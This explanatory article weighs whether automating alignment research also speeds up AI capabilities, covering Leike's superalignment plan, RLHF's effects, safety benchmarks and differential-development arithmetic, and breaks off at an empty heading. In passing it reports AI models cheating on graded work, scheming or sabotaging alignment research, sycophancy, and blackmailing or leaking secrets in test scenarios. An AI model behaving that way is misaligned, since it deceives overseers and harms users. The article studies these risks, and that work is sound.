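# Does automating alignment research also speed up AI capabilities?

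## The plan to automate alignment research, and why it is disputed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. AI companies do both, and they have begun to hand parts of the research to AI systems. Several companies plan to use those systems for alignment research in particular. Supporters of the plan see no other way for safety work to keep up with the technology. Critics expect it to make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, without enough alignment progress to compensate.

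"Alignment" refers to a system's aims, not its competence or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) gives the examples of an aligned system that is too stupid to do what its user wants and one that runs a massive phishing attack because its user is a scammer.

### One experiment, two fields

Automated machine-learning (ML) research means using AI systems to do the work of ML researchers, such as proposing, coding, running and interpreting experiments. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed researchers about their work. One described it as a cycle of looking for an important problem with room for progress, working out an approach, and then doing the "raw execution work". In 2026, Epoch AI divided the workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rated how far current systems automate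 each task on a scale from 0 to 5.

Alignment and capabilities research involve much of the same work. Suppose a small language model gives in whenever a user insists on something false, a failure that researchers call sycophancy. To fix it, a researcher reads about earlier remedies, chooses a change to the model's training, writes the code, trains the model on a graphics processor (GPU), and checks its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave this job to AI agents for ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents a very similar job with a capabilities goal, which is to take a language model that has had only its initial training and raise its score on a given benchmark.

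| Step | Alignment: Chen and colleagues | Capabilities: *PostTrainBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a training change | Search the literature on one failure and propose a method | Choose data and a method for the target benchmark |
| Write the code | A self-contained training program | A training pipeline from scratch |
| Run it | About 30 minutes on one GPU, over many rounds | As many attempts as fit into 10 hours on one GPU |
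| Read the results | Safety scores, and a check that general ability has not dropped | Score on the target benchmark |
| Catch cheating | An AI monitor reads the code before training | An AI judge looks for test data in the training set or a swapped model |

An agent that gets better at writing and running code for alignment experiments also gets better at doing so for capabilities experiments. The two kinds of experiment differ in the metric they measure and in the prior judgement that this metric is worth improving.

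In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Jan Leike, the plan's best-known advocate, similarly divided the tasks of alignment research into two groups. The first is ordinary ML engineering (implementing experiments, running them, and looking at the results), which he expected the ML field as a whole to automate. The second is work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would help people supervise very capable systems, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike thought there was a lot of this work because the problem is "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagree about which directions are promising. Speeding up alignment relative to capabilities would mean automating those judgements too.

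### From a blog post to a research programme

The plan goes back to March 2022, when Leike, then at OpenAI, published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is already useful to someone. Leike proposed building a system that would help find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the alignment problem once and for all. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) later specified the level of skill, defining an alignment MVP as an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at alignment research and aligned enough for people to trust it with the work.

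OpenAI made the idea its official approach within months. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) explains that nobody knows an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and that finding one is probably very difficult. Building a system that does alignment research faster and better than people seemed more practical. The document also says the plan could fail because even the least capable model useful for the research might be unsafe to run until someone has properly aligned it. In that case, OpenAI could expect little help from its own systems.

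In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever to automate alignment research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated the team's goal as building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would help align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The team gave itself until mid-2027, and OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

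OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival company, to "continue the superalignment mission", as he wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. His new team's topics included automated alignment research.

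Anthropic has since run the experiments that OpenAI's team had planned for. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set a group of AI agents to work on an open problem in alignment. They still relied on the 2022 argument that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that an automated researcher turns computing power into progress. Anthropic more cautiously describes the August experiments as "early positive signals" for automating one kind of alignment work.

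### How the bootstrapping is supposed to work

The plan requires a model capable enough to do research. Leike told Filan that he was not working on making models that capable, because plenty of other people were. Alignment researchers have to find ways to train the model to do the research honestly and to tell whether it does.

Developers have mostly trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of what they prefer. This stops working when people can no longer tell good research from bad. Leike proposes scalable oversight, a family of techniques that use AI to help people judge difficult work. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and a second model writes a critique of it. People are poor at finding bugs, but they can usually confirm one that the critique points out. A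 person working with the critic can then supervise a model on a harder task, and that model can in turn help people supervise even harder tasks.

The next step is validation, for which Leike wants tests that are not used in training, so that the model has not simply learned to pass them. Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do, could provide one such test, because a researcher might find evidence inside the model that it is plotting against its developers. OpenAI also intended to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

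Under Leike's plan, a model that passes would start with the modest task of working out how to align the next version of itself. That version, somewhat more capable, would then do the same for its successor. Repeating this enough times is meant to produce automated researchers that can align superintelligence. Leike expects their methods to look quite different from today's, and they may include mathematical guarantees.

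Two features of the plan make the first link easier than it may sound. People can give the automated researcher small tasks ("suggest the next experiment") and piece the results together, so it does not have to pursue long-term goals. It also does not have to compete in a market. Making a model safer can reduce its performance, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax, and a chatbot with a high alignment tax will lose customers to its rivals. A laboratory can accept a less capable research assistant, because its alternative is to hire more people.

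Carlsmith gives a more general argument for building an alignment MVP first. Aligning a system as good as a top human expert is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align an MVP and then use its help for the rest. But being able to align an MVP doesn't mean they could align a superintelligence unaided, so there may be worlds in which they can succeed only by building an MVP first. The argument is sound, but it shows only that aligning an MVP is no harder. If it is also no easier, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2022, building one first gains nothing. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but grants that one can dispute this.

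Much also depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research. Leike holds that evaluating such research is easier than producing it, a claim that was disputed immediately. In the discussion on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a link post for his essay, one commenter illustrated the concern with numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible texts would look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and that 2^100 of these are correct. A system that picks a promising-looking text at random then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, which is effectively zero. Selecting more strongly for texts that impress the reviewer will not help. The system must itself tend strongly towards the truth, and that is what "sufficiently aligned" would have to mean.

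Another participant objected that the same counting argument, applied to human authors, would wrongly imply that nearly all persuasive human proposals are bad. The participant agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but argued that good work soon becomes easier when the review is long and well-informed critics are looking for flaws. This framing seems better, although the answer then depends on how well such reviews work for alignment in particular.

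Errors in the chain can also build up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a version of the plan in which agents help to build a safety case, an argued body of evidence that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. Humans hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. Each safety case must include an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent is not secretly scheming. If that agent will do alignment research too, the case must also include an estimate of whether anyone will be able to assess its research well enough to judge its successor. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even without sabotage, this process could produce a convincing safety case for a badly misaligned system, because errors are harder for people to spot in automated research than in human research.

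In a toy calculation where each of five generations of automated researchers has an independent 95 per cent chance of passing on sound alignment, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. The chance per generation could change: supporters hope it rises as the researchers improve, and critics fear it falls as the work becomes harder to check.

Some versions of the plan keep people in the process. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from what he calls hand-off, the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or sound. People could keep supervising an MVP, though they might step in only when they notice a problem.

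### Why human labour might not keep up

The case for taking these risks is that human safety researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI-driven capabilities research. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable ones. In the safety loop, people use capable AI systems safely to improve their ability to handle the next ones. He is most frightened by scenarios in which fast, plentiful AI labour drives the capabilities loop while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Those humans run out of time unless the problem turns out to need little work or the world slows AI development down considerably.

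Alignment researchers are scarce. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), safety accounts for between less than 1 per cent and 2 per cent of all publications on AI. Leike imagined automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". One thousand years of work per week would equal the output of some 52,000 people, nearly ninety times the number in the field in 2025.

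Getting there requires almost complete automation. If people keep 10 per cent of the work and AI does the rest in no time, output can grow at most tenfold, because the human share still takes as long as before. With 1 per cent left to people the limit is a hundredfold, and with 0.1 per cent a thousandfold. This is why Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks. It is also why the judgements in his second bucket matter so much to the plan, since an AI that only writes and runs the code would soon have to wait for instructions.

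### Three positions

Some, including Leike, argue that automated research will arrive whatever safety researchers do, so they should use it for alignment. Leike adds that alignment would gain more than capabilities research from the same help because it is by far the smaller field. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause in AI development, and he wants people to try "extremely hard" to automate alignment research despite the many ways it could fail.

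Others hold that laboratories' investment in automated research speeds up capabilities more than alignment. The same agents can do both kinds of work, and the company that owns them decides which. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that AI companies have no detailed, publicly auditable plans for their future automated researchers, while the incentives to use them for capabilities "will be extremely strong". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may also be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

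On a third view, safety researchers should work on techniques such as interpretability and leave the automation to others. The companies have strong reasons to automate ML research themselves, so one more safety researcher adds little to that effort and could add more in areas where few people work. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that its plan underemphasised interpretability and that it was underinvesting in it. Some alignment research may also have to be done in sequence, in which case a burst of machine labour at the end cannot make up for a late start. A participant in the discussion of Leike's essay gave this as a reason for people to do alignment research in advance, but thought it about equally important to get good alignment research out of early AI systems.

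## When alignment work is also capabilities work

Alignment researchers could advance capabilities long before AI agents did any research. They developed RLHF, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew a great deal of money and attention to AI. People still disagree about whether developing RLHF brought dangerous AI closer, and by how much.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of safety work. For example, a change that raises a model's score on a safety test may leave its other capabilities unchanged, or it may also make the model more capable in general. A more capable model may avoid accidents as well as cause worse ones, so the paper does not regard the general gain as bad in itself. It argues that a better safety score that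 comes with such a gain no longer shows that overall risk has fallen.

An externality includes only the progress that the alignment work causes. If another company would have made the same discovery a week later, the externality is that the discovery came a week earlier.

### Techniques, findings and tools

Alignment work can advance capabilities as a side effect in three ways. An alignment technique can make models more useful. Capabilities researchers can build on alignment findings, such as what interpretability reveals about a model's internals. And tools built for alignment research can be used in any other research. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because a company that keeps its alignment findings from rivals still improves its own products with the technique, and its capabilities team can still use the tools.

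An automated alignment researcher is a tool in this sense, but it also depends on techniques. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, an undated blog post, says that research is hard to evaluate and that an AI can exploit flaws in how its work is graded. A company therefore needs alignment methods before its automated researchers are very useful, and alignment researchers who supply these methods also help to build automated capabilities researchers. The post adds that if the methods fail, people will catch the early systems cheating and judge them useless, which would give the world more time. That is reassuring only if the failures are easy to see, and Bowkis and colleagues expect many errors in automated research to be hard to spot.

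Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a form for researchers to note how their work might speed up AI capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, includes a completed copy. In it, the paper expresses hope that better RLHF will help with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, but acknowledges that better models of human preferences may also make state-of-the-art systems more capable, "hastening existential risk".

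### What RLHF did for GPT-3

A language model that has had only its initial training continues the text it is given. If a user asks it a question, it may answer or write five more questions, since both are plausible continuations. RLHF trains it to do what the user asked.

OpenAI's procedure for its model GPT-3 had three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each output a number r, and the training fits these numbers to the formula

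P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If output A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. If A scores two points more, it predicts 88 per cent. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs with a high reward, and a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model that imitated the contractors.

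*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported the results for three new models, called InstructGPT, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Human judges preferred the outputs of the smallest one to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it to follow instructions. The additional training for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

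This is a large gain in usefulness from an alignment technique. People preferred the small model because it did what they asked, not because it had more knowledge or ability than GPT-3. Much of the gain was elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has. The 85 per cent also includes the effect of imitating the contractors' answers, so it overstates what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

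### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work as a necessary first step in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, he recalls, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the problems that would arise once it worked. The more ambitious methods he favours, such as letting AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected a similar argument. They thought safety researchers had enough neglected problems to work on, and could leave general advances to the rest of the field and use them later.

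Christiano also thinks the harm was small, because imitation works nearly as well as RLHF and commercial developers would have eventually adopted RLHF anyway. He says that keeping AI bad at doing what people want in order to slow it down is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He thinks that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly. He would rather they catch up gradually, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

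Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of research investment. Christiano replied that people had not noticed how good language models already were. ChatGPT was easy to use and went viral, and he thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

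Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on ChatGPT's effect. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably accept this, and guessed that such an increase might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by one to two weeks. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. This calculation leaves out what Habryka saw as a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

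Christiano later guessed that his own part in the work had sped things up by a few tenths of a per cent over the period, or "a few days". The figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

These are all guesses based on thin evidence. The most direct comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. However, OpenAI may have changed other things too, and since text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of human feedback. On the other side, one critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but relied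 on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most scientific work is to make things happen sooner and in a different way. This answers the dilemma, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived early for alignment research, it also arrived early for everyone else, unless companies were slow to adopt it. To some extent they were, since ChatGPT came five years after the first results.

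Christiano also argues more generally that safety research should account for only a small share of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to advance capabilities. This seems about right for RLHF. The argument applies poorly to automated alignment researchers, because a company could run very large numbers of them and use their skills directly for capabilities work.

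### Step-by-step prompting as a precedent

Some people also credit alignment research with contributing to today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. An early step was the elicitation trick in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), which added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to prompts. On one set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share that a GPT-3 model solved from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Two years later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length without any such prompt.

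This counts as an externality only if alignment research led to the trick and the trick led to the reasoning models. The evidence for the first link is weak. The best-known papers on step-by-step prompting came from ordinary machine-learning research. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that several people independently invented the underlying technique of deliberate reasoning, "often with alignment as the inspiration", but the claim is hard to check.

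The second link is more plausible, because the trick showed everyone that written reasoning helps. But the trick may not have been necessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek did instruct the model to reason before answering, so the company had not entirely dropped the idea.

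A related technique, rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution instead of only for the final answer, has a clearer origin in alignment. Lightman and colleagues, including Leike, hoped it would make models reason in ways people endorse. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) they reported that a reward model trained this way picked out correct solutions to 78.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, against 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers. Alignment researchers did produce a capabilities gain here. But DeepSeek tried the technique and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts, so this gain was not essential to reasoning models either. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a much weaker precedent than RLHF.

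### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

If alignment and capability often rise together, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far the benchmarks of the time allowed this. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on a common scale. Each model's capabilities score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve scores along which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

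Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

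| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in work on scalable oversight | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in work on scalable oversight | 0.777 |
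| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

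Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with model capability, including the two that measure human preferences, which RLHF trains for. A company could have raised these scores by training a larger model. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so making models more capable would not have solved that problem.

Sometimes the result depended on the metric. A calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says 60 per cent. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims certainty. It is overconfident but gets a better score, 0.10, because the Brier score also rewards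 accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier-based calibration and accuracy. With a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was 0.201.

These correlations show that more capable models score higher on a benchmark. They do not directly measure capabilities externalities, which occur when work on the benchmark makes models more capable. Researchers could test for that by applying a safety technique to one model and measuring its general abilities before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Chen and colleagues already check that their agents' fixes do not lower general ability, and the same scores could reveal a rise. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop comparing methods on a single model once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to build better benchmarks, but their further conclusion that alignment theory is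 "counterproductive" as a guide to research goes well beyond what the correlations show.

The study is also two years old, and later work has partly confirmed and partly complicated it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They confirmed an earlier warning that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test developers report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often correlated only weakly with each other. A low correlation with capability therefore does not show that a benchmark measures safety, as Ren and colleagues had cautioned.

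Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline metric correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. The headline metric was also easy to game, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

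Other results in the same preprint suggest that more capable models are not necessarily safer. In fictional scenarios that tempted 21 models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more capable ones tended to behave somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44), though the correlation was only −0.16 across 40 models. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on which company made them. These results are tentative because the samples are small. The R-Judge correlation of 0.16, for example, was 0.85 in an earlier test of only nine models by Wang and colleagues.

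### The case for techniques that improve both

Some alignment researchers regard a capabilities gain as an advantage because it gives companies a reason to adopt the safer technique. If a technique has no drawbacks, and so carries no alignment tax, a company has no reason to leave it out. If it makes the product better, the tax is negative. Lightman and colleagues said this was true of rewarding individual steps in a model's solutions to math problems.

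*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that alignment work may commonly advance capabilities too. In a survey it reports of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 per cent disagreed that the field should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. This shows that most of them accept the trade-off, but it isn't evidence that the trade-off is a good one. Judd Rosenblatt, head of the company AE Studio, suggests that an agent whose goals include other agents' goals might also have better social skills, since many of those skills may depend on caring about others.

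*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* explains why profitable safety could matter. Companies choose among the methods they know by looking at the effect on their business over the next 3 to 12 months. Researchers who discover a safer method that is also profitable, a "windfall", can change what companies do without persuading them to sacrifice anything. RLHF is a good example, because companies adopted it without being forced to and it made chatbots better at following instructions.

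However, a company can adopt the profitable part of a technique and leave out the rest. One commenter on the negative-tax post gives the example of an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions before it acts. The developer can have it check whether an action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. The ethical check takes slightly longer, so its alignment tax is small but positive. Predicting consequences makes the agent more capable either way.

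A technique can also be commercially worthwhile today and fail on the systems that most worry alignment researchers, as Leike expects of RLHF. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that RLHF teaches a model to avoid mistakes that people would find, whereas the aim is for it to avoid all the mistakes it knows about. Wide adoption of RLHF has not solved that problem, and the low cost of making today's chatbots helpful is weak evidence of what it would cost to align a system that people can no longer check.

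The more profitable a technique is, the sooner companies would have developed it on their own, which also weakens the case for safety researchers to do the work themselves. Christiano makes this point about RLHF. Safety researchers may still get such a technique adopted earlier or in a safer form. They add more where companies have little reason to act, such as on failures that customers do not notice or even like. Sycophancy may be one of these, since users who enjoy being agreed with have no reason to complain.

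## How much faster alignment must go for a speed-up to help

Alignment researchers whose work also advances capabilities often defend it by saying that it advances alignment more. This defence relies on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and in what order. He therefore recommended trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, as vaccines protect against biological weapons. With some exceptions, he considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally.

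Nielsen (2024) writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that differential technological development has attracted particular interest in connection with synthetic biology and superintelligence. A simple model can show how much faster alignment must advance than capabilities for a speed-up to help.

### The ratio of two speed-ups

Suppose that dangerous AI systems are T years away at the current pace, and that alignment researchers do r researcher-years of work each year. Automation then multiplies the pace of alignment work by a and the pace of capabilities work by c. The dangerous systems now arrive in T/c years, and until then alignment work proceeds at r · a researcher-years per year. The total that researchers finish in time is

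r · T · a/c.

Without automation, the total is r · T, so automation increases it only if a is larger than c. If alignment requires W researcher-years, the total reaches W only if a/c is at least W/(r · T).

As a purely illustrative example, suppose T is 5 years, r is 100 researchers and W is 900 researcher-years. Without automation, the researchers finish 500 of the 900 researcher-years in time, so a/c must reach 1.8 for all the work to be finished.

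| Scenario | a | c | Years left | Researcher-years of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1 | 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Alignment gains more | 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| Capabilities gain more | 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 375 |

Alignment research goes three times as fast in both scenarios with automation. If capabilities research goes four times as fast, alignment researchers finish a quarter less work than they would have without automation. So when a company reports a threefold speed-up in its alignment research, readers also need to know how much capabilities research sped up to tell whether this helps. Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. Companies also influence both speeds by how they divide their staff and computing power.

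The value of a should count only work on problems that must be solved before dangerous systems arrive. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, criticises RLHF for helping more with the alignment that commercial products need than with the kind that would prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone. If automation triples the pace of the first kind of work but doesn't speed up the second, a is 1. With c at 1.5, researchers then finish only 333 of the 900 researcher-years of work they need.

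The table also assumes that automation starts today. If it instead starts after three years, people will have done 300 researcher-years of alignment work, and two years of capabilities work will remain. With a = 3 and c = 1.5, that remaining work takes 1.33 years, and researchers add 400 researcher-years of alignment work in that time. The total of 700 is too low, even though a/c is still 2. If automation starts after one year, the total is exactly 900.

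Some safety researchers therefore want AI to become good at alignment research earlier relative to other milestones. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, another forum post, quotes Greenblatt and Stastny, who want AI to be able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. The post opposes this plan, partly because capabilities research needs many of the same skills. It also argues that people's inability to trust AI systems with the research will delay handing it over more than the systems' lack of skill will. An untrustworthy system that is good at alignment research would raise c without reliably raising a.

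### Work that more researchers cannot shorten

The ratio treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, but some research steps must be done in order. Suppose the 900 researcher-years include a chain of steps that takes four years however many people work on it. Without automation, researchers have time to complete the chain but can't finish the rest. With a = 3 and c = 1.5, they can do enough work in total, but they have only 3.3 years for the four-year chain. They fail unless automation also makes the serial work at least 1.2 times as fast.

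More generally, if the chain of serial alignment work takes L years and automation multiplies its speed by s, then s/c must be at least L/T. For example, if L/T is 0.8 and capabilities research goes four times as fast, the serial work must go at least 3.2 times as fast. This requirement is separate from the one on a/c, and running more copies of an AI researcher does nothing to meet it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical alignment research, argues against the "it advances alignment more" defence on the grounds that some alignment work must be done serially. In his toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four pieces that take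 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the same research completes all 900 parallel person-years.

This example leaves only one year to spare, so a small change in either direction matters. Making the serial work just over 4 per cent faster would fit 25 years of it into 24. The disagreement is about whether anything can speed up serial work, and Soares doubts it. He thinks technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation has learned enough from them to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a large field could not complete them in five years. He also suspects that skilled alignment researchers add less to one another's work than the model implies, because each tends to push in a new direction.

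Soares thinks only some alignment research is serial. Many people could study an existing AI system's behavior at the same time, but a theory of how minds work may depend on someone spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He is therefore more tolerant of theoretical work that might advance capabilities, as long as researchers avoid publishing advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer.

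One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. Another participant answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that many engineers could help build a solution once somebody had worked out what it would involve. David Demitri Africa (2026) gives this answer some support in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*. He argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research, and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He does not expect AI to replace human judgement there within 18 months. If he is right, a will rise sooner than s.

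Capabilities research may have serial parts too, as another commenter on Soares's post pointed out. If so, alignment researchers who contribute only to the parallel parts would hardly speed up AGI. This argument works only if building AGI requires fundamentally new insights. If companies can build it by scaling up and refining current methods, more researchers and computing power will get them there sooner.

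One commenter replied that nobody needs a complete theory of alignment at the outset if each generation of AI can help align the next, as in Leike's plan. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It divides a long series of tasks into shorter ones, and AI can help with the later tasks. But alignment has to stay ahead of capabilities with each generation, and the commenter thought this would probably require developers to agree not to build systems more powerful than they know how to align.

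Some serial work also can't begin until AI reaches a certain level. One commenter gave the example of interpretability researchers, who could make little sense of what small networks had learned from images of handwritten digits but could interpret most of the corresponding parts of larger networks trained on more varied images. For such work, how long researchers have to study capable models before dangerous ones follow matters more than when the capable models arrive. Another participant guessed that each doubling of a similar interval, between understanding the basic shape of AGI and building strong superintelligence, could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value. One sceptic expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, which would make the interval negative. Another asked why capabilities research by safety-minded people should lengthen the interval instead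 of making it both start and end sooner.

Soares's argument therefore shows that a favourable a/c is not enough, though not that every speed-up is harmful. Anyone who relies on a favourable a/c also has to explain how the slowest part of alignment research will finish in time. That part may be difficult to identify, since researchers often learn from the parallel work which questions matter.

### What a single project must achieve

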